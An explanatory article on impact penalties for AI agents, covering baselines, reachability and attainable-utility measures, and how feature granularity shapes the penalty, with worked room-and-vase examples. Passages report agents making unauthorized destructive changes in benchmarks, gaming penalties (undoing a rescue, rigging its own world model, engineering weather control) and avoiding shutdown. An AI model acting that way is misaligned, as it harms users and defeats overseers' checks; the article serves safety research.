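# How fine-grained the features of an AI impact penalty should be

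## Impact penalties and the features they depend on

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much an action changes the world, or the agent's own options, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Designers use it to discourage side effects, meaning damage that the agent does on the way to its goal and that nobody thought to forbid. Measuring change requires a description of the world, and designers have to decide how detailed to make it. If the description is too detailed, almost every action counts as a drastic change and the agent may do best by never moving, but if it leaves out too much, the agent can do real damage without being penalized.

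### Why a task reward is not enough

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and a list of everything breakable has no natural end. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no incentive to preserve the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

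*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers find it fairly easy to write down because the task is their reason for building the agent. The second covers how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. Designers get this part wrong more easily because it has to cover everything else that could happen. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part. The rationale is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for will more often hurt than help.

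Agents built on language models now provide many examples. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave frontier coding agents 150 benign programming tasks, each with a hidden test for one particular kind of damage. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without appending the same text again. The agent meets the condition by emptying the second file. Chen and colleagues searched for tasks that provoke harm, so the 37% figure does not estimate everyday behavior. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates of harm for office work, also on tasks with built-in traps. The 11 models it tested made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Of the 207 file-related incidents and exploits in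 *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, where a task reward is least likely to measure it.

### Reward minus penalty

The formal work on impact penalties comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Here, the *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. A *Q-value*, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then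 acts as well as possible. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step.

With these in hand, most proposals for an impact penalty fit one formula:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s_t) = r_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state the agent has reached at time $t$, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $d$ measures how far $s_t$ deviates from $s'_t$. The penalty weight λ, written as β or μ in some papers, determines how heavily impact counts against task reward.

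*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to explain why an agent's side effects should be penalized rather than forbidden. In the first, an agent walking from one point to another can save a little time by breaking a vase. In the second, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it. With a penalty of suitable weight, the agent would still break the eggs to make the omelette but would not break the vase to save time.

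### Three baselines

Which changes the agent is penalized for depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the state of the world when the agent began. It works well when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant to show what happens when other things change it too. A dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is an irreversible departure from the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. It did so with two of the three deviation measures described below.

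The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a belt. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

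To remove this incentive, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. But some damage takes time to appear. For example, a vase that the agent has just set on a moving belt is still intact. Implementations therefore use a model of the environment to simulate several further steps of doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the results.

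Stepwise inaction also has problems. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a subtler case in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent leaves the house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. It is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once outside, it gets no credit for closing the door, because the vase would now break if it did nothing. They recommend measuring inaction from the start instead. Lindner and colleagues think neither version is satisfactory, since measuring from the start permits harmful undoing, while the stepwise version gives the agent no reason to undo harm it has set in motion.

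### Three measures of deviation

All three measures concern what the agent could still do from the state it is in. Two of them rest on *reachability*. For states $x$ and $y$,

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for distance. Reachability is 1 when the agent is already at $y$, shrinks as $y$ gets further away, and is 0 when there is no way to get there. With $\gamma_r = 1$ distance stops mattering, and reachability is just the agent's best chance of ever arriving.

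*Unreachability* measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Its weakness is that any irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty.

*Relative reachability* (RR), which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as the remedy, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state, compared with the baseline:

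$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The sum runs over the set $S$ of all states, and the maximum with 0 means that only losses count. Suppose a room has two vases and nothing else in it can change. It has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the intact room, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach two, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty relative to the intact room is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in either case.

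The *attainable-utility difference* replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary rewards, reward functions that have nothing to do with the task and serve only to measure what the agent could achieve:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Here $V_r(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under auxiliary reward $r$. If an auxiliary reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, its value is very close to the reachability of that state, so RR is roughly the special case of the attainable-utility difference that uses one such reward per state and counts only losses. The attainable-utility difference also counts gains. Turner and colleagues defend counting gains with the example of an agent that is about to be shut down. If the agent avoids shutdown, it can achieve more than it could have when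 switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this gain.

This difference is the core of attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that Turner and colleagues introduced. Their penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ compares Q-values, with ∅ standing for the no-op:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The AUP penalty uses a sum where the previous formula uses an average, and divides it by a scaling term, usually the total auxiliary value available after a no-op. The idea behind AUP is that an action that interferes with many arbitrary goals probably also interferes with the goal the designer intended. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps this form but replaces the Q-values with scores from arbitrary evaluators, such as smaller language models.

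### Features, abstractions and granularity

Every formula above assumes that the states are already defined. They are in a small simulated world, but in a real room the designer has to define them. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan can count as unchanging or constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the state. The designer can't avoid this choice by recording everything. Armstrong and Levinstein pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that everything an agent does or fails to do has some physical impact, because it leaves particles in different places and the differences compound.

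A *feature* is a quantity computed from the state, or from the agent's observation of it, on which the penalty can depend. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write it as a function from states to numbers. For example, a feature could be 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is not. An *abstraction* is a rule that sorts states into cells and treats all states in a cell as the same. A list of features produces an abstraction in which two states share a cell when they have the same value for every feature. RR then averages over cells instead of states. In AUP, auxiliary rewards computed from the features are equal in any two states that share a cell.

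*Granularity* is how many differences between states the features keep, and finer features keep more. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition. An abstraction $\phi_1$ is finer than $\phi_2$ if any two states that $\phi_1$ treats as the same, $\phi_2$ treats as the same too:

$$\phi_1(s) = \phi_1(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_2(s) = \phi_2(s')$$

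Adding a feature to a list can therefore only make the abstraction finer or leave it unchanged. Two different lists, however, may not be comparable in fineness. A list that records only vases and one that records only carpets each keep differences that the other drops, so it is sometimes more useful to ask which differences an abstraction keeps than how fine it is.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used abstraction for other purposes. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the goal as grouping similar states without changing anything important about the problem. If the task has a known reward, a designer can check this by seeing whether the agent still earns the reward. Designers have no such check for an impact penalty, which they use because they have not managed to write down everything that is important.

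Poorly chosen features can make an impact penalty go wrong in two ways. *Over-penalizing* means giving a large penalty to actions that do no harm anyone cares about. *Under-counting* means giving little or no penalty to actions that do real harm. A badly chosen λ produces similar symptoms, an idle agent if it is too high and a destructive one if it is too low. But bad features need a different fix, because changing λ multiplies the penalty for every action by the same factor. If walking across the floor counts as a bigger change than breaking a vase, it will do so at every λ. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. At most values of λ the agent does not act, and at values low enough for it to act, the penalty no longer prevents the harm.

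### A room, a vase and some scuffs

A small example shows both errors. A robot has to cross a room in $k$ steps, each of which leaves a permanent scuff on the floor. Nobody minds the scuffs, but the room also contains one vase, and its owner would be very upset to lose it. Crossing the room is worth 1, and breaking the vase on the way saves the robot 0.1 because it doesn't have to slow down to steer around the vase. The features exclude the robot's own position, so only lasting changes to the room can count.

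If the designer records only whether the vase is intact, every state of the room falls into one of two groups, vase intact or vase broken. A robot that leaves the vase intact then counts as having changed nothing, even if it has damaged the floor. This feature matches what people in this room care about, but the designer could only have chosen it by already knowing what they cared about.

A more cautious designer, unsure what matters, records the vase and every scuff, which makes the abstraction strictly finer. Each step now causes a permanent change that is recorded alongside the vase, and nothing marks it as trivial. The robot must make $k$ of these changes to do its job, so the penalty risks being too high.

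A third designer records neither the vase nor the scuffs, perhaps because they took the features from another room. All states then fall into a single cell, so no action counts as a change, even breaking the vase.

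## Deciding which details of the world to leave out

A few features can describe the room with the vase, but a real environment has billions. Even an agent's smallest movement changes many of them, if only by shifting air molecules. Designers therefore have to decide which differences between worlds the penalty should ignore. Armstrong and Levinstein made an early proposal for doing this on a very large scale.

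### Twenty billion questions

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a real chance of happening, the AI's start signal passes along a wire and through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. If $X$ is the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it fails, the penalty should compare how likely each future is given $X$ with how likely it is given $\neg X$.

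Armstrong and Levinstein sort worlds into cells and compare each cell's probability with and without the AI running. Comparing fully described worlds one by one does not work, because any such world either contains the running AI or doesn't. Its probability is therefore zero in one of the two cases, and every AI would count as having changed the world completely, even one that only made a cup of tea.

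In "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", the designer begins by picking a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The paper suggests that a superintelligent AI would call for millions of these, if not billions. Nobody has to care about any particular variable, because the hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

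Continuous variables need bins, because hardly any two worlds have exactly the same air pressure. Armstrong and Levinstein ask for "sensible" bins without elaborating, but the edges between bins can cause problems. If the bins are whole degrees of temperature, a rise from 20.99 to 21.01 changes the bin, while the much larger rise from 20.01 to 20.99 does not. Using probabilities reduces this problem. If the temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree, a shift of 0.02 degrees changes the chance of landing above a given edge by at most 1.6 percentage points.

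Next, the designer removes variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity consumption must be removed, but the whole county's can stay if the AI's share is too small to detect against normal variation. This step is difficult because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, people might report and discuss the bare fact that the AI had done something, and this could affect economic policy. Even Shanghai share prices would then depend on whether the AI is on.

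Each combination of binned values forms one cell $c$, and the penalty is the largest difference in any cell's probability:

$$R = \max_{c} \big| P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X) \big|$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI estimates both probabilities itself. The definitions can also be rough. For example, "closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" can mean the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist.

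### Why more variables can weaken the penalty

Suppose that with the AI off, the future is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 cells, and that with the AI on, it is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 other cells. Nothing that could happen in one case could happen in the other. Yet each cell's probability differs by only 0.001, so $R$ is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the *total variation distance*, gives a very different answer:

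$$TV = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c} \big| P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X) \big| = \frac{1}{2} \times 2000 \times 0.001 = 1$$

That is the highest value it can take.

The two measures also respond differently to granularity. Merging two cells adds their differences together, and since $|a+b| \le |a|+|b|$, merging can never raise the total variation distance. But it can raise $R$, which jumps from 0.001 to 1 if the designer merges the 1,000 cells that are possible with the AI on. Adding variables splits cells, so it can lower $R$ and loosen the constraint that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the variables to tighten.

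If the only variable records whether civilization survives, an AI that is certain to end civilization has an $R$ of 1. Adding 20 variables that record independent fair coin tosses, none of them affected by the AI, splits every cell into about a million. $R$ then falls to about one in a million, while the total variation distance stays at 1. A second AI that leaves civilization alone but rigs all 20 tosses raises the probability of one cell from about one in a million to 1, so its $R$ is almost 1. The penalty for rigging the tosses is therefore about a million times the penalty for ending civilization, and no choice of λ reverses that order.

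A defender of the proposal could reply that a dangerous AI would not leave the future so spread out. Armstrong and Levinstein expect a powerful, unconstrained AI to produce a highly optimized future, with the probability concentrated on few outcomes. Some of this would happen without the AI trying, because a stock exchange that no longer exists, for example, gives a blank and very predictable signal. If nearly all the probability ends up in one cell, $R$ comes close to 1, as it should.

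But this requires the AI to determine nearly every variable on the list. $R$ can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell, whether the AI is on or off. If the AI leaves alone 20 variables that are as unpredictable as coin flips, $R$ stays at or below one in a million however firmly it controls the rest, and the list probably includes far more than 20 such variables, like the air pressure in Dhaka. Careless destruction may not concentrate probability at all. An agent penalized for concentrating probability also has a reason to leave details to chance.

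Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and a designer would do well to use one. Another option is to look at variables one at a time. Naiff and Goel restate the proposal with a list of numerical features and suggest, as one possible measure, the expected size of the largest change in any single feature. Adding a feature can't lower this number, so including coin tosses can no longer hide the end of civilization. But the features now need comparable units. Also, if the two worlds come from separate random draws, unpredictable features will differ between them even when the AI has done nothing. Comparing each feature's probability distribution with the AI on and off avoids this second problem.

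### Chaos and the incentive to do nothing

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones. Any action soon leads to a state that looks very different from the one that would follow a no-op, so harmless and harmful actions both incur a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect agents in such systems to be either idle or barely restrained.

The robot from the previous section shows why there may be nothing in between. It earns 1 for crossing the room, or 1.1 if it breaks the vase on the way. Suppose that every way of crossing incurs the same maximum penalty of 1. A careful crossing is then worth $1 - \lambda$, a careless one $1.1 - \lambda$, and standing still 0. The robot stands still if λ is above 1.1 and breaks the vase if λ is below 1.1, so no value of λ makes it cross carefully.

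Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how a penalty that counts such fine details can be too permissive. If every available action will rearrange the atmosphere, the agent incurs no extra penalty for choosing one that puts a hurricane where it wants one. A capable agent might also build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather or incur a penalty for doing so.

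An impact penalty can be sensitive to some actions without causing problems. Lindner and colleagues distinguish actions that an agent needs for most tasks, such as moving, from unusual ones, such as firing a weapon. A large penalty on the unusual actions does little damage because the agent can do without them. The designer mainly has to make sure that ordinary work does not cause large changes in the features.

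Better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent with a powerful physics engine predicts that walking across a room will alter next month's weather, and it is penalized for the difference. An agent with a crude model can't work out that effect, so it predicts the same weather either way and receives no penalty. According to the Arbital entry, an AI might therefore look safe all through training and stop being safe later, when it adopts a more detailed model in which every action affects everything. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless advise against keeping the agent's predictions poor, since it needs good ones to avoid real side effects.

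Coarser features are only a partial remedy. Lindner and colleagues note that small disturbances can grow until they change even coarse features, such as the weather on a given day. Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* includes two cases that suggest how coarse the features can be. In both, an AI has to cool a data centre. In the first, it can cool the building normally or start an ice age. Both options disturb individual air molecules equally, but they have different effects on regional averages. In the second, normal cooling moves hurricanes around, sending some to empty land, while the harmful option sends hurricanes into industrial countries to cut their emissions. The total number of hurricanes is about the same either way, so a global count would not reveal the harm. The designer needs to include something like the number of people in each storm's path.

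Lindner and colleagues also suggest replacing the single baseline state with probabilities averaged over every disturbance that does not come from the agent. To see why this could help, suppose a hurricane forms whenever an odd number of a million tossed coins land heads. Turning over one coin always changes whether a hurricane forms, but the probability of a hurricane stays at one half if the agent can't predict the other coins. Normal cooling is like turning over one coin. To steer a hurricane, the agent would have to know how the other coins landed, and then its action would change the probability. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

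Researchers disagree about whether every large effect of a small action should count. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for the winning candidate partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. They would not call this high impact, because any number of small things could have swung the same election. Filan is less sure, since an agent that can settle many close calls could push the world a long way in one direction. Comparing probabilities is a compromise, which would penalize the breakfast substantially if the AI could tell how it would affect the vote, and not at all if it had no idea.

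One objection to counting only what the agent can foresee is that an AI could release a poison without knowing who will be hurt, a case the Arbital entry raises. Whether the penalty registers this harm depends on the features. Suppose the poison reaches a million people and gives each of them a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. If the features record each person's survival separately, and the penalty is the largest change in probability for any one feature, the penalty is 0.001. If a single, coarser feature records whether the poison killed anyone, its probability goes from 0 to almost 1, so the penalty is almost 1.

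### Limiting what the agent perceives

Another way to remove detail is to give the agent weaker senses. An agent that can't detect air molecules will treat two rooms that differ only in the positions of those molecules as the same, as people do. But some things people care about are also hard to perceive. An agent with human senses could let an odourless poisonous gas into a room and notice no change.

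It is better to limit the penalty's features than to limit the agent's sensors. The designer can include a gas reading in the penalty and leave out the positions of individual molecules, and the agent can still use everything it perceives to plan.

An impact penalty should combine coarse features with the best predictions available. People rarely blame each other for butterfly effects, the distant results of tiny actions in a chaotic world, because nobody can foresee them. If a penalty ignores these effects too, by using a cruder model than the agent plans with, the agent could work out which small disturbance leads to a useful storm, cause it on purpose, and incur no penalty because the cruder model treats storms as unforeseeable.

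Designers may find it hard to maintain their chosen level of detail. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system might change its own representation of the world to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control the granularity. Naiff and Goel add that an agent that estimates its own impact has an incentive to alter its model until its estimate is low.

### Automatic filters

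Reinforcement learning researchers have recently built several methods that automatically filter out irrelevant detail, to help agents learn tasks when most of what they observe is a distraction. Some methods keep what matters to the task, and others keep what the agent can affect.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, take the first approach. Their example is a self-driving car, which must track traffic lights but not the leaves on nearby trees. They rely on *bisimulation*, a rule that puts two situations in the same cell only if every action leads to the same rewards and to the same probabilities of reaching each cell next. The coarsest grouping that satisfies the rule keeps exactly the details the agent needs for the task. Their method achieved the highest average score on a standard set of simulated control tasks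 with distracting backgrounds.

Bisimulation based on the task reward is close to the worst possible filter for an impact penalty. Once a robot has passed a vase, its future rewards are the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so the coarsest bisimulation puts both states in one cell. The filter discards whatever the task reward leaves out, which is what an impact penalty is meant to protect. A designer could replace the task reward with a set of auxiliary rewards, but would then have to choose rewards that depend on everything worth protecting.

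Some of this research treats the two approaches as one. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) uses a formal model that splits the underlying state into a task-relevant (endogenous) part and task-irrelevant (exogenous) noise. *Exogenous* usually means unaffected by the agent's actions. The vase fits neither part, because the robot can break it but the task does not depend on it.

A filter that keeps whatever the agent can affect would keep the vase. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) find these variables by running the agent for 200 steps at a time, 80 times under a simple exploratory policy and 80 times with completely random actions. They measure each observed variable's average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and test whether it differs between the two sets of runs. If it does, the agent's actions must affect that variable, and the filter keeps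 it. In 11 of 12 settings, with up to 100 distracting variables, agents that used the filter matched agents that had been told the right variables. In one simulated reaching task with the hardest distractors, agents that used the filter scored 907, while agents that received every variable scored 8.

Liu and colleagues' filter compares distributions over many runs, much as Lindner and colleagues recommend. This makes it useful for measuring impact, although Liu and colleagues did not design it for that. An agent's movements may alter every later gust of wind, but if the gusts are equally strong on average in both sets of runs, the filter will normally leave out the wind.

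It also has two weaknesses as a filter for an impact penalty. It would keep the scuffs on the floor along with the vase, because the robot's actions change both. And it can find only the effects that show up in short runs of more or less random behavior, so it would miss a vase on a high shelf if the robot never happened to reach it, although a trained robot might. On real hardware, the random actions could also do damage, and Liu and colleagues say this stage needs safeguards.

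Other methods assume the division from the start. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns a compressed description of camera images in two parts, one that responds to the agent's actions and one that changes on its own, and uses only the first for control. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) likewise treats part of the state as unaffected by the agent's actions. In a chaotic world, this is strictly true of almost nothing. The assumption can still be a good approximation for an agent that cannot predict or steer its distant effects, but it gets worse as the agent becomes more capable.

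### Checking a list of features

These filters can shorten a list of candidate features, but they don't distinguish scuffs from broken vases. To do that, a designer can write two more lists, one of routine changes that must carry no penalty and one of harms that must carry one, and then look for features that tell the two apart.

| Task | Must cost nothing | Must register | Feature that separates them |
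|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room | Scuffs, moved air | Broken vase | Whether the vase is intact |
| Work in an occupied room | Air currents | Poisonous gas | Gas concentration |
| Cool a data centre | Different weather on a given day | Ice age | Regional temperature averaged over years |
| Cool a data centre | Hurricanes over empty land | Hurricanes over cities | People in the storm's path |
| Append one file to another | New timestamps, temporary files | Emptied source file | Contents of files the user did not ask to change |

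An abstraction $\phi$ should leave out the differences made by routine changes and keep those made by harms. If a routine change takes the world from $s$ to $s'$, then $\phi(s)$ should equal $\phi(s')$, and if the change is a harm, then $\phi(s) \neq \phi(s')$. When $\phi$ misses a harm, the designer should add a feature for that harm. Making every feature finer would probably also cause the penalty to count routine changes such as scuffs again.

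Routine changes can add up. If one scuff leaves the room in the same cell, then so do ten thousand, even though the floor may have worn through by then. If a thousand repetitions of any routine change would belong on the list of harms, the designer needs a feature for the running total, such as the thickness of the floor in millimetres.

Changes that the task itself requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, belong on neither list. They may incur some penalty, as long as λ is low enough that the task is still worth doing. Breaking the same eggs would be harmful if their owner had wanted to hatch them, and no feature of the eggs distinguishes the two cases.

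The designer should repeat the check whenever the agent's model of the world changes, because an effect that the old model could not predict may now show up in the features. The list of harms will also be incomplete, but proxies can partly make up for this. Naiff and Goel point out that a penalty can use a feature nobody cares about for its own sake if a large change in it means a large change in something people do care about. For example, the moon's disappearance would count as a high impact because of everything else that would follow. For a coding agent, the number of files changed outside the project folder could be a similar proxy, since a large number would probably mean that the agent had changed something the user cares about. Each of these extra features also has to pass the test for routine changes, or the agent may go back to doing nothing.

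## Calculating how finer or coarser states change the penalty

Finer features give the agent more to disturb, and they increase the penalty under unreachability. They often don't increase it under relative reachability (RR) or the attainable-utility difference with random auxiliary rewards. With those two measures, finer features can raise the penalty for scuffing a floor while lowering the penalty for breaking a vase, or they can lower both.

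Small rooms are enough to show how finer or coarser states change the penalty, because the formulas mostly reduce to counting states. Krakovna and colleagues calculate the penalty only for a room with two vases, but their definitions also determine it for rooms with scuffs, lamps or wallpaper.

### Unreachability

Making features finer can never lower the unreachability penalty $1 - R$, where $R$ is reachability. An agent that returns to the baseline's fine cell is also back in the coarse cell that contains it, so $R$ is at least as high for the coarse cell as for the fine one.

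The extra penalty may be unrelated to harm. If the only feature is whether the vase is intact, crossing the room incurs no penalty and breaking the vase incurs the maximum penalty of 1. If the features also include permanent scuffs, the first scuff already brings the penalty to 1, so breaking the vase after that adds nothing.

A penalty that is always at its maximum does not necessarily stop the agent from acting, because the agent stands still only if standing still is penalized less than acting. Krakovna and colleagues found that in the sushi restaurant, an unreachability penalty measured from the starting state had about the same effect as no penalty, because the starting state soon becomes unreachable whatever the agent does.

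### Permanent details under relative reachability

In the room with two vases, the penalty for breaking one is 1/2 when $\gamma_r = 1$. If we replace the second vase with a patch of floor that scuffs permanently, there are still four states, and the penalty for scuffing the floor is also 1/2.

Each extra patch of floor doubles the number of states, and each permanent change halves the number that the robot can still reach. After $k$ scuffs, with the vase intact, the robot can reach a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the states. Breaking the vase halves that fraction again. The penalties are therefore

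$$\text{crossing} = 1 - 2^{-k}, \qquad \text{extra for breaking the vase} = 2^{-k-1}$$

With three scuffs, the penalty for crossing the room is 0.875, and breaking the vase adds only 0.0625. These features make the penalty too large for walking and too small for breaking the vase. Patches of floor that the robot could scuff but doesn't touch don't affect either number.

The order of events doesn't change the total penalty. With the stepwise baseline, three scuffs add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and breaking the vase afterwards adds 1/16. If the robot breaks the vase first, that adds 1/2 and the scuffs add 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The total is 15/16 either way, which is 1/16 more than for a trip with three scuffs and no broken vase. This could mislead a designer who tests the penalty by having the robot break the vase as its first action. The test would show a penalty of 1/2, but when the robot plans the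 whole trip, breaking the vase adds only 1/16 to the total.

### Which penalty weights work

Whether these numbers matter depends on λ. Let $v$ be the value of doing the task safely and $p$ the penalty for doing so. Let $g$ be what the agent gains by causing the harm on the way, and $q$ the extra penalty for the harm. The agent has three options: idleness is worth 0, the safe route $v - \lambda p$, and the harmful route $v + g - \lambda(p + q)$. The safe route beats the harmful one when λ is above $g/q$, and it beats idleness when λ is below $v/p$. The workable range of λ is therefore

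$$\frac{g}{q} < \lambda < \frac{v}{p}$$

In the room with the vase, crossing is worth 1 and breaking the vase gains 0.1. Under RR, the workable range shrinks quickly as the number of recorded scuffs grows:

| What the features record | Penalty for crossing | Extra for breaking the vase | Workable λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase only | 0 | 0.5 | Anything above 0.2 |
| Vase and 1 scuff | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 to 2 |
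| Vase and 2 scuffs | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.8 to 1.33 |
| Vase and 3 scuffs | 0.875 | 0.0625 | None |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | None |

With three scuffs, λ would have to be above 1.6 to protect the vase and below 1.14 to make a safe crossing worthwhile, so no value does both. The robot stands still when λ is above about 1.17 and breaks the vase when it is lower. With neither feature, breaking the vase adds no penalty, so no λ prevents it.

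A common way to tune λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel point out that this assumes there is a "safe and effective" range between a useless agent and a harmful one, and that the range may be hard to find or unstable. Lindner and colleagues add that lowering λ in fixed steps might skip the range entirely. With three scuffs, no such range exists, and the robot breaks the vase as soon as λ is low enough for it to move. Overman and Bayati adjust λ during use, raising it when they observe too much harm and lowering it otherwise, but this cannot create a safe and effective range if the choice of features has ruled one out.

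Rearranging the inequality shows how much over-penalizing a task can tolerate. A workable λ exists only if

$$\frac{p}{q} < \frac{v}{g}$$

In the room, crossing is worth 10 times the gain from breaking the vase, so the penalty for crossing must be less than 10 times the extra penalty for the vase. With $k$ permanent scuffs, the crossing penalty is $2^{k+1} - 2$ times the extra vase penalty, which is 6 times for two scuffs, 14 for three and 2,046 for ten. Designers can also raise the limit of 10 by making harm less profitable. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, which leaves little to gain from a harmful shortcut.

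Even if a workable range of λ exists, it may be too narrow to find safely. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), by TurnTrout (Alexander Turner, the first author of "Conservative Agency"), gives a condition that guarantees some margin. If every catastrophic plan has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable one, and the usefulness of the plans differs by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then λ can fall to a third of the value at which a reasonable plan becomes the agent's best option before a catastrophic plan could become the best.

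RR can easily fail this condition because it never exceeds 1. If crossing the room has a penalty of 0.875, the penalty for destroying everything in it can be at most 1.14 times as large. For a penalty 10 times that of routine work to be possible, routine work must have a penalty of 0.1 or less, but a single permanent scuff recorded as its own feature already has a penalty of 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the table includes some narrow workable ranges that do not meet it.

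### Details that the agent can undo, or cannot change at all

Details that the agent can undo cause much less trouble. Suppose the room contains lamps instead of scuffs, and the robot can switch them on and off freely. If the lamps have $M$ possible settings, the room has $2M$ states. The robot can reach all of them while the vase is intact, but only $M$ once it is broken. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 1/2 however large $M$ is, and there is no penalty for switching a lamp.

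This holds with $\gamma_r = 1$, where only permanent losses count. In Krakovna and colleagues' conveyor-belt experiment, the agent with the inaction baseline rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt when the discount factor was 0.99. It didn't put the vase back with undiscounted RR, because taking a vase off the belt is reversible.

Discounting also makes the penalty depend on the number of lamps. If each switch takes one step, then breaking the vase in a room with $m$ lamps costs

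$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+\gamma_r}{2}\right)^m$$

At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 with no lamps, 0.30 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. In a room with many lamps, most states are many steps away, so their discounted reachability is already low before the vase breaks, and losing them adds little to the penalty. The penalty for switching a lamp shrinks by the same factor, so the penalty for breaking the vase is still 100 times the penalty for one switch. The designer can compensate for the shrinkage by raising λ.

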